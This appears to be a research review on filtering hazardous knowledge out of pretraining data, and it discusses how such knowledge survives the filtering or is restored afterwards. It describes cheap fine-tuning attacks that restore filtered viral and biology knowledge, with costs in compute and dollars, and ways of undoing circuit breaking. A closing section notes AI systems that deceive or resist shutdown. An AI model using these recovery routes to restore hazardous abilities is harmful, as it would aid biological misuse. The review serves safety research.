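Even the best token classifier disagreed with 11% of the labels from the autoencoder. To find out what a worse one would do, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random. If a classifier has accuracy *a* and a fraction *r* of its decisions are flipped, the error rate becomes

error = 1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − (1 − *a*)*r*

If a classifier is 89% accurate, flipping 10% of its decisions raises its error rate from 11% to about 19%. Each further increase in errors did less damage than the one before, so improving a good classifier may help more than improving a poor one.

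A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to remove much more text. Even a poor classifier tends to remove a larger share of the medical text than of the harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left. In tests on models with up to 521 million parameters, aggressive filtering gave a better balance between losing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge as models grew. But it also made each model worse at everything, so the developer needs extra compute to make up for the bad labels.

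The classifier's training labels can be fairly rough. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents and gave every token the label of the text around it. Token classifiers trained on these labels made only slightly worse filters. Rathi and Radford also trained a larger classifier on the labels of a much weaker one. The larger classifier outperformed the weaker one at labelling tokens, but not at labelling documents.

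Labeling individual tokens instead of whole documents may not suit every method. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression, which trains the model against the unwanted subject during pretraining. Suppressing whole medical documents made the subject harder to relearn than suppressing individual tokens. Noise in the token labels may partly explain this, but the researchers did not systematically vary their classifier's quality.

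### Confining the knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

With knowledge localisation, the model still trains on the hazardous text, but the training procedure steers what the model learns from it into a reserved set of parameters, which the developer deletes at the end. Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. It builds on gradient routing, a method some of the same researchers proposed in 2024.

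Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information between words, and hidden units, which process the information at each word. In their largest experiment, the team reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in every layer. What happens in a training step depends on the label of the text:

- **Labelled hazardous:** the model reads the text with all its parameters, and the training program calculates how each should change. It then cancels every change outside the reserved part, so only the reserved part learns.
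- **Labelled harmless:** the program switches the reserved part off before the model reads the text. Only the other parameters learn, and they learn to work without the reserved part.
- **Unlabelled:** the program carries out an ordinary training step, in which any parameter can change.

Most text can stay unlabelled. In the largest experiment, the team labelled only 10% of the harmless articles, chosen at random. In practice, a classifier could label only the documents it can classify with high confidence and leave the rest unlabelled.

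A document the filter misses goes unlabelled, but the model may still store much of its content in the reserved part, an effect researchers call absorption. For example, if the model has already learned from labelled recipes to use the reserved part for the village's cooking, an unlabelled recipe from the same village will tend to activate that part too. Much of the new learning then happens there and disappears when that part is deleted.

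Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. Without any masking, Spanish text changed the reserved parameters much more than English text did. But both languages changed the other parameters by similar amounts, which fits absorption less well. The team suspects the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

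To measure how much knowledge escaped, they worked out how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same level of Spanish:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need / Spanish tokens that the labels missed

When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the model learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage for a filter is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any text the filter misses. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed below 2% even when the labels missed 40% of the Spanish. Leakage fell as model size increased from eight million to 64 million parameters.

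The team also varied how often the labels wrongly marked English as Spanish. Whenever the labels missed some Spanish, masking left the model knowing less Spanish than filtering did. In most of these cases, masking also left it with worse English.

The larger experiment used Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The team aimed to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They compared three methods: masking, a weak filter that removed articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives each model's penalty, which is how much less compute, as a percentage, an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

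| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The filters have negative penalties for general knowledge because those models used the time saved on biology to train on more general articles.

Shilov and colleagues conclude that masking gives the better trade-off because, when the models were matched on other knowledge during training, the masked model knew less biology. The choice is less clear for the finished models, since the weak filter removed nearly as much biology as masking did and did far less harm to medicine and chemistry. The researchers acknowledge that filtering looks practical in this setup, but argue that frontier models might learn a subject from the few documents a filter misses. If they do, masking could be worth its extra compute,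 but the models in this study are too small to show whether they do.

### One module for each subject

With selective gradient masking, a developer can get two models from one training run, one with the reserved part deleted and one with it intact for trusted users. In the Wikipedia experiment, however, even the intact model was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. Looser masking reduced that penalty to 30%, but it also reduced the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%, which was lower than for either filter.

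Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer, next to a much larger core. For an input *x*, the layer's output is

output = core(*x*) + Σ *s*ᵢ · moduleᵢ(*x*)

where *s*ᵢ is 1 if module *i* is switched on and 0 if it is off. A hospital's copy could run with the virology module and a bank's with the cybersecurity module. Before releasing an open-weight model, the developer would delete the hazardous modules altogether.

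When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both process it, and the module always learns from it. In the main experiment, the core also learned from such papers half the time. Letting the core learn from them makes the model better at the subjects it keeps, but puts some hazardous knowledge in the core, where nobody can delete it. The core always learns from general text, sometimes with a random module switched on, so that it works with or without the modules.

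In a smaller experiment on children's stories, this sharing improved the model on the topics it kept, but also on those it was meant to lose. Roland and colleagues score a model by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss. When the core always learned from the special topics, rather than never, the ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 for the topics the model kept and from 0.69 to 0.89 for those it was meant to lose.

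The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on about 16 billion tokens of general text plus 40 million tokens for each of four subjects. Three subjects were covered by papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and the fourth was code in Lisp, a less common programming language chosen to represent specialised code. The researchers tested five profiles, one with general knowledge only and four that each added one subject. GRAM roughly matched separately filtered models on general text, on the subject each profile kept and on the subjects it excluded. Virology performance also held up when all four modules were on, which suggests that a single model could offer all 16 combinations of subjects.

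Filtering needs a separate training run for each profile, so five profiles take five times as much compute as one GRAM run. The saving would grow with more profiles, but a developer who wants only one filtered model saves nothing. Roland and colleagues got the same saving by training a single model on general text and then adding a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for each subject. The adapters worked about as well as GRAM for one subject at a time, but worse when several were active at once.

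GRAM's other advantage appeared when labels were missing. The team hid half of the labels in the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. The filter treated unlabelled text as harmless, whereas GRAM let the core and all the modules learn from it. The compute ratio for the removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. General knowledge was slightly better with filtering (0.99 against 0.96). Roland and colleagues think absorption explains GRAM's advantage on the removed subjects, but they haven't tested this directly.

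A random half of the labels were hidden, so the labelled text still included plenty of documents like those whose labels were hidden. A real classifier is more likely to miss a particular kind of document, such as forum threads, and the reserved parameters may then never learn to respond to that kind. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests monitors with systematic blind spots and applies gradient routing to models with up to 32 billion parameters. But it adds adapters to already pretrained models, and its blind-spot tests concern behaviours learned through reinforcement learning. It is still unknown whether absorption would work for hazardous facts that a classifier consistently misses in pretraining.

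### Comparing the methods

| Method | Labels needed | Cost | Largest pretrained model | What remains after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | One for every document; the model learns fully from any it misses | One training run per version; loses useful text in flagged documents | 6.9 billion parameters (O'Brien and colleagues) | Whatever the missed documents taught |
| Token-level filtering | One for every token; the classifier can learn from rough labels | One training run per version, plus a small classifier | 1.8 billion (Rathi and Radford) | Knowledge from missed tokens and, with masking, from context; biology slightly weaker |
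| Selective gradient masking | Confident labels for part of the text | About 5% of compute on general knowledge, more on neighbouring subjects | 254 million (Shilov and colleagues) | Leakage into other parameters, below 2% in the main Spanish test |
| GRAM | Subject labels; half can be missing at random | One training run for all versions, plus extra parameters and a more complex procedure | 5 billion (Roland and colleagues) | Whatever the core learned from the removed subjects |

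The last column is the hardest to compare because each team removed different subjects and measured the result differently. Fine-tuning a model to restore the knowledge is a stricter test of what remains. On Wikipedia, the masked model needed about as much fine-tuning as the filtered models to recover its knowledge of biology.

### Other languages, images and larger models

These experiments provide very little evidence about hazardous knowledge in other languages. Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish itself, which is easy to recognise from its words, rather than a subject that appears in both Spanish and English. A classifier trained on English virology might miss the same material in Chinese, and a model that learned it from the Chinese text might be able to use it in English. With GRAM, Chinese papers on virology might activate the virology module because of their subject, or mainly change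 the core because of their language. Researchers could test this with a harmless subject by labelling only the English documents and asking the model questions in both languages.

All of these experiments also used text-only models, so they don't show how well the methods would work on images. A diagram may show a whole procedure without any of the words that a text classifier detects, and a scanned page may contain those words only as a picture. Token filtering would need labels for parts of an image. Computer vision researchers can already divide images into meaningful regions using few or rough labels, and Rathi and Radford suggest using that work to improve labels for text. Nobody has shown that hiding part of a diagram would remove the knowledge it conveys.

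The measured trends for larger models are encouraging. Rathi and Radford found that filtering set larger models back further than smaller ones, and Roland and colleagues found the same for filtering and GRAM between 50 million and five billion parameters. But the two largest sizes in the GRAM study had only one run each. The team also changed part of the training procedure at five billion parameters, which made the version that kept its virology module better at virology than they intended.

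These trends compare filtered and unfiltered models of the same size. A growing gap between them doesn't mean large filtered models stay ignorant. In Rathi and Radford's results, filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly. Suppose every hundredfold increase in compute improves a filtered model's medical knowledge as much as a tenfold increase improves an unfiltered model's. Each hundredfold increase then widens the gap, measured in compute, tenfold, but the larger filtered model still knows more medicine than the smaller one.

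The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, in which attackers plant documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. In that research, the number of planted documents needed stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. If hazardous knowledge works the same way, a filter that misses a fixed percentage of hazardous documents will fail once the corpus is large enough, because the number it misses grows with the corpus.

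## How easily does a filtered model regain the knowledge?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on the kind of documents that the developer's filter removed. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make this difficult. To measure this tamper resistance, researchers fine-tune a filtered model on the missing subject and record how much computation and data it needs to match an unfiltered one. If they stop before the model catches up, they learn only that recovery takes more training than they tried.

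### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the biology papers that accompany the WMDP benchmark. The longest runs took about 10,000 steps (parameter updates) and covered 305 million tokens. In earlier research, safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with such safeguards. Rathi and Radford report that filtering was ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method when they fine-tuned models to restore medical knowledge.

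It is less clear how much of the knowledge had returned by the end of the runs. O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as resistant up to that point, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, cite the same runs as evidence that recovery takes up to 10,000 steps. Either way, the attack was cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run takes close to ten hours on a single H200, a high-end AI processor, and costs about $50 if the attacker already has a suitable dataset.

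The 305 million tokens are also only about 1/1,800 of the model's pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues agree that this number of tokens is small in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the computers, code and expertise to run thousands more.

### Circuit breaking and unrelated text

Circuit breaking, the form of unlearning that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next. It trains small sets of extra parameters at several layers to keep the activations for harmless text as they were, while moving those for hazardous text to right angles with the original ones.

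Suppose training moves the activations for a hazardous sentence from (3, 4) to (−4, 3). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0, which means they are at right angles. A later layer that responds to the pattern (3, 4) no longer responds to these activations, so the model can't use the information from that pattern in its answer. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

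The team also fine-tuned the models on general Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. Someone can therefore undo circuit breaking without any hazardous documents, and a company might undo it by accident when fine-tuning a model on its own files. An attacker seems to need text at least related to the missing subject to restore a filtered model's knowledge.

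Circuit breaking did better than filtering against some attacks that don't change the model's parameters. When the prompt included 16 sample questions and answers, the filtered models revealed more hazardous knowledge than the models with circuit breaking. The filtered models also got more multiple-choice questions right when the team manipulated their activations. They did not improve on the cloze questions, which don't show the options, so the team suspects that the manipulation mainly helped the models exploit the multiple-choice format. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to both attacks.

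### When the answer is in the prompt

Filtering keeps facts out of a model's parameters, but a user or a search tool can still put them in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet use the abstracts of biology papers to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions intended to be trivial for a layperson with the abstract and hard without it.

Filtered models did well on this open-book test. Models with circuit breaking did poorly even though they were given the answer, because the method interferes with how a model processes hazardous text and not only with the knowledge it has stored. A model with both safeguards could therefore resist fine-tuning and the open-book test separately, but no model resisted the combination when the team fine-tuned it first and then supplied the abstract.

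Filtering may not achieve much if a model can use a search tool to find whatever the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same tool directly, so the model would add little. That is only partly convincing, because the novices studied by Zhang and colleagues did far better with models than with the internet alone. Some of that help, though, may have come from knowledge that a filter would remove.

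The open-book test also leaves out most of the work of searching, because it gave the models the one passage they needed. With a search tool, a model would have to choose the right search terms, recognise wrong or outdated sources, and combine what it finds, all of which are easier with expertise.

Suppose one web page says that the village thickens its soup with breadcrumbs, another says ground almonds, and a travel diary describes the soup as pale and slightly sweet. A model that knows the region's cooking might realise that only the almonds fit the description, while a model that doesn't might pick whichever page came first. But the second model could also look up the background, and if it is good at general reasoning, it might then do nearly as well as an expert.

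O'Brien and colleagues did not test this. Researchers could give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tool and documents, some of them wrong, and compare how often each model reaches the right answer. If the filtered model did much worse, filtering would still be useful for models that can search.

### Removing viruses from protein models

The most detailed measurements of recovery come from protein language models. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which biologists write as strings of letters. The models train on millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters. They can then help predict a protein's structure or the effects of a mutation.

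Maiwald and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, pretrained such models from scratch, using a design called ESM-2. They defined six nested sets of proteins:

- tier 0: all viral proteins, plus closely related proteins from other organisms;
- tier 1: all viral proteins;
- tier 2: proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi;
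- tier 3: proteins from viruses that infect humans;
- tier 4: proteins from viral pathogens of particular concern;
- tier 5: proteins from influenza A.

They trained models with each of tiers 0 to 3 removed, and used the two narrowest tiers only for testing. The widest filter removed 4.8% of the entries in the database and the narrowest removed 0.11%. The models ranged from eight million to three billion parameters, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens. At three billion parameters, they trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two widest filters.

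The team tested how well the models predicted hidden letters in protein sequences, ranked mutations by their effect, and identified distant parts of a protein that touch when it folds. At every model size, filtering made predictions worse for viral proteins but hardly changed them for other proteins. The effect on viral proteins grew with model size. For mutations, the team measured the rank correlation between predictions and laboratory results, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with all viral proteins removed from the training data. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

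The results behind these averages varied widely between viruses. At three billion parameters, retroviruses accounted for more than three quarters of the damage to letter prediction. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation predictions had become worse. In the family that includes influenza, those predictions hardly changed. The unfiltered models were best at predicting retroviruses, so they had the most accuracy to lose there. A low score after filtering is not evidence that the filter worked if the unfiltered model also does badly.

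The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral sequences. The table shows how much computation a filtered model needed to match the scores of an unfiltered one of the same size. The amounts are ranges because the team checked the scores only at intervals. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| Parameters | Predicting hidden letters (exaFLOPs) | Ranking mutations (exaFLOPs) |
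|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

Even the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. The repaired model also seemed as good a starting point for further work as a model trained on unfiltered data. When the team trained both models on laboratory measurements, their scores on viral proteins ended within 0.001 of each other. Recovery made the 650-million-parameter models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, which is unlikely to deter an attacker.

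Some of the lost ability returned without any viral data. The team trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, and its correlation for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, but only 33% on a second set of tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Wikipedia text had no such effect in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, but that text is much less related to the missing subject. Harmless material from a neighbouring field may be more useful to an attacker than unrelated text.

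The results might differ for other models. The team trained each model only once and used a design that does relatively poorly on viral proteins. They stopped training well short of ESM-2's usual amount, while the effect of filtering was still growing. They tried only one kind of attack, so others may take less effort.

### Do larger models need more data to recover?

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that larger filtered models needed more tokens to recover. They had expected larger models to need fewer, because they learn more from each step. The larger models did improve faster, but filtering had also left them further behind. Every model had trained on the same amount of data, so the fraction of pretraining tokens needed for recovery also grew with size. The team notes that this contradicts a finding by Rathi and Radford in text models.

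The evidence for this trend is stronger among the smaller protein models. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters, the computation needed to recover letter prediction rose by a factor of 9 to 16, while the number of parameters rose by a factor of 4.3, so the larger model must have needed roughly two to four times as many tokens. The three-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much computation per token as the 650-million-parameter one, and its recovery took three to six times as much computation, so it may have needed anywhere from 0.75 to 1.4 times as many tokens.

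The two studies also differ in that Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more pretraining text, while Maiwald and colleagues kept the amount fixed. Suppose a model ten times as large needs five times as many tokens to recover the knowledge. As a fraction of pretraining text, that is a fivefold increase if the amount of text is fixed, but a decrease by half if the text also grows tenfold. The disagreement may therefore come partly from the choice of measure, and an attacker would care more about the absolute number of tokens.

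### Two tests of Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight model that processes DNA sequences. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, so that it would not help people design viruses that infect humans. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version on 110 genomes of human-infecting viruses. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect bacteria.

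The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each letter. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4. On the 110 genomes used for fine-tuning, the median fell from 3.84 to 2.16, but some of that drop may be memorisation. On 12 other human-infecting viruses, it fell only from 3.83 to 3.55. The fine-tuned control reached 3.73 on those 12, and the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant.

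Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could recognise mutations that help SARS-CoV-2 escape antibodies, although it had never trained on that virus. Given one mutation that does this and one that doesn't, the fine-tuned model would rank them correctly about 59% of the time. The original model scored about 50%, which is chance, and a specialised tool reached 80%. Fine-tuning therefore restored a little ability, but nobody knows what share of the lost ability this was, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. The team also had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model reads at once, which may have limited its performance.

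Recovery was faster when the fine-tuning data included close relatives of the virus being tested. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) left one species out of the fine-tuning data but kept others from the same genus. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one H100 processor, Evo 2 predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. When they left out a whole genus, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 20% in one experiment and did not fall significantly in another.

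Wei and colleagues also tested predictions of how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. After about 29 hours of fine-tuning on one processor, the average rank correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model trained without a virus filter. That is still a weak correlation, accounting for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings. An attacker can restore the predictive ability of an unfiltered model with little computing power, but for these viruses that ability may be limited.

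### Cheap computing and scarce data

If the cost of computing were the only obstacle to regaining the knowledge, filtering would be a weak safeguard. At the computing price of $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, the experiments by Wei and colleagues cost between about $3 and $116. Maiwald and colleagues suggest, however, that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Restoring their largest model took roughly 0.25% to 0.4% of the computation used to pretrain it. At the same percentage, recovery would cost $250,000 to $400,000 for a model that cost $100 million to train, which would stop most individuals but not a well-funded group. Nobody knows whether the percentage would stay the same. The fine-tuning runs by O'Brien and colleagues used only about 0.06% of the pretraining computation.

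O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main obstacle may be getting good data. Their own attacks relied on a collection of papers already assembled by the WMDP project, whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They suggest a dataset for fine-tuning could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert input. Truly hazardous material might be even harder to collect, because knowing what to include takes more expertise. As a precaution, they did not publish the text their filter removed.

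The WMDP figure is a poor guide to an attacker's costs, however. It covers cybersecurity and chemistry as well as biology, and it includes writing and checking thousands of exam questions. The papers already existed. An attacker might also manage with a smaller or less carefully chosen collection, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the quality of such a dataset affects the result.

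Data is a much smaller obstacle to retraining protein and DNA models, because most of the relevant sequences are public. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that filtering slows or deters attackers in such cases but doesn't block them. It adds that AI agents that write and run code could reduce the time and skill needed to retrain a model.

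Only one attacker has to succeed, because that person can upload the altered model for everyone else. Getting the data and skill needed to restore the knowledge must therefore be too hard for the most capable person willing to share the result, not just for a typical user. Scarce data may provide real protection when the knowledge is unpublished or only an expert could easily identify it, but it provides little when the missing data is in a public archive.

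### Controlling access to the data

If data is the main obstacle, governments could try to keep the most dangerous data scarce. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter access controls for data that is more useful for training a dangerous model. They argue that computing and code are now widely available, while biological data remains costly to produce and requires expertise.

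| Level | Kind of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| 2 | Properties such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Properties such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
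| 4 | Variants more dangerous than the natural virus, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

For the two highest levels, scientists would work in trusted research environments. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models. For models trained on the most hazardous data, the environment would also block export of the model's parameters, since these could contain the hazardous knowledge.

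Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal against them. The authorities would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because sharing the data quickly could save lives.

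The proposal assumes that a model needs data closely related to what it is supposed to do. In the protein study, which supports this assumption, Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families. The damage was mostly limited to those families, so the models had not learned much about them from other viruses. Wei and colleagues' trouble in transferring knowledge between genera also supports the assumption. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will survive and spread, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels are meant to protect. If future models can do this reliably, the levels would need revision.

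The rules would also cover only newly created data, so they would not have prevented any of the recoveries in these experiments, which relied on existing sequences and papers. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that 46% of biological AI models share their training data publicly. It also found that only 1.4% of notable biological models other than large language models have any safeguards, so for most of them an attacker would have no safeguards to remove.

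Controls on data could still matter for measurements that laboratories haven't made yet, especially of how particular mutations change a virus. A developer could then release a filtered model with less worry that someone would retrain it on those measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues think such controls will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules, because a dataset published in one country is available everywhere.

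## Does filtering work for tendencies as it does for facts?

Removing biology text from the training data reduces a model's knowledge of biology, even if an attacker can later restore it. Developers have also filtered out toxic text for years, with less success. A model trained only on inoffensive text can be as easy to turn abusive as any other, and sometimes easier. If filtering changes a model's knowledge but not its tendencies, it will help only against hazards that depend on knowledge.

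### Removing toxic and harmful text

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) tests models with unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. It reports that further pretraining made models less toxic when they wrote without a prompt, but they could still write toxic text when a prompt led them to it. Longpre and colleagues instead filtered toxic text out before pretraining. Their models wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it.

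Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested whether filtering makes later safety training last longer. They rated web text for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. They then trained the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A model pretrained without filtering complied with almost no harmful requests after this training, but it complied with 38.8% once the team had fine-tuned it on harmless school mathematics problems. A model pretrained only on text rated 0 did worse, complying with 43.8% after the same fine-tuning.

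Maini and colleagues think the filtered model had seen too little harmful text to learn how to respond to it. The rate fell when they put the subject matter back in edited form. Adding harmful passages that a language model had rewritten with context and warnings lowered it to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request lowered it to 25.1%, and adding articles explaining why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. The full method also marked harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining, then steered the model away from continuations likely to produce that tag. It reached a rate of 8.4%.

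The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is small, and a lack of harmful examples may not be its only cause. Keeping only the safest text also removes a lot of ordinary material, and Maini and colleagues warn that this can reduce a model's factual knowledge. The gains from the added text are larger and more convincing.

### Why some toxic text can help

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to pretraining data. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web dataset, plus posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive content. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so a loss of useful data could not explain the results. They trained two models for each mixture.

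They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer the better of two answers. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged and shifts the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. The table compares models trained with no 4chan text and with 10%. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on the models' continuations of prompts from a test called Toxigen. Loss is measured on ordinary web text.

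| Method | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

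The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but every detoxification method worked better on it. The gain was large for steering and DPO and slight for supervised fine-tuning. Strong steering lowered toxicity the most, but it also raised the loss by about 0.6, which roughly halves the average probability the model gives to the right next token. Weak steering is the more useful result, because it cut toxicity to 16.3 with little increase in loss.

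Li and colleagues explain this by how a model represents toxicity. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions to keep them in, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If *v*ᵢ is a direction of length 1 for concept *i*, they define its entanglement as

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

Suppose the product is 0.8 for toxicity and slang. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity then also pushes them 0.8 units away from slang, and the model loses some of its informal English. If the product is 0.2, the same push hardly affects slang. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell sharply as the team added examples of it. In the larger models, simple classifiers applied to the activations also detected toxic text slightly better if the model had trained on 4chan.

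The benefit of training on 4chan text had limits. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose again beyond that. Adversarial prompts, optimised by an algorithm to draw out harmful answers, succeeded about 80% of the time on unsteered models with or without 4chan text. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the model trained with 10% 4chan text. A user of an open-weight model could also leave out the steering, and the model trained on 4chan text would then be more toxic than the clean one.

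### A hypothesis about facts and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know why the effects of their biology filter had lasted when those of filters for harmful text had not. They took two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and tried to make them comply with harmful requests. One attack placed examples of compliance in the prompt, and another fine-tuned the models for about 1,200 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with answers. Filtered models were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on average and were substantially more vulnerable to examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking protected both models well.

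The weakness to prompts is more significant because of how the answers were scored. An automated grader judged whether each answer was correct and specific, as well as whether the model had refused. A filtered model that knew less about harmful subjects should have had an advantage, yet it did worse. The models were small, however, and O'Brien and colleagues caution against assuming that larger ones would behave the same way.

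They speculate that Maini and Li's explanation, that a model must understand harmful behaviour to avoid it, applies only to tendencies. A developer can filter out precise facts that appear in few documents, but a model can presumably learn toxicity or compliance from many kinds of text.

A model that has never read the village's almond recipe has no information that the soup contains almonds. But it can insult the soup without having read an insult about it, because it has learned the words "soup" and "disgusting", and a hint that insults are wanted is enough. A procedure with ten steps and eight plausible options at each has 8¹⁰, or more than a billion, possible versions, while there are only two options when choosing whether to comply or refuse. A handful of examples can settle that choice, but they can't pick out one procedure from a billion unless they contain information about it.

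The hypothesis would be in serious doubt if a filter removed a tendency so thoroughly that restoring it took as much fine-tuning as restoring the biology knowledge did, or if a model learned a precise fact from text that neither stated nor implied it.

How well filtering works may depend on how precise something is and how few documents teach it, rather than on whether it is a fact or a tendency. Berglund and colleagues invented a chatbot, Pangolin, that answered in German. That is a tendency, but a model could learn it only from the descriptions of Pangolin, and the version trained without them never learned it. A fact that appears in thousands of documents, such as the capital of France, would be about as hard to filter out as rudeness.

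### Text about AI systems

Web text contains many stories and papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model told that it is an AI assistant might act accordingly, much as other models have acted on descriptions of invented chatbots. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They used O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model as the baseline and pretrained three more:

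- one without most text about AI, after a word filter had flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents;
- one with extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems misbehave;
- one with the same amount of synthetic text in which AI systems face similar temptations and behave well.

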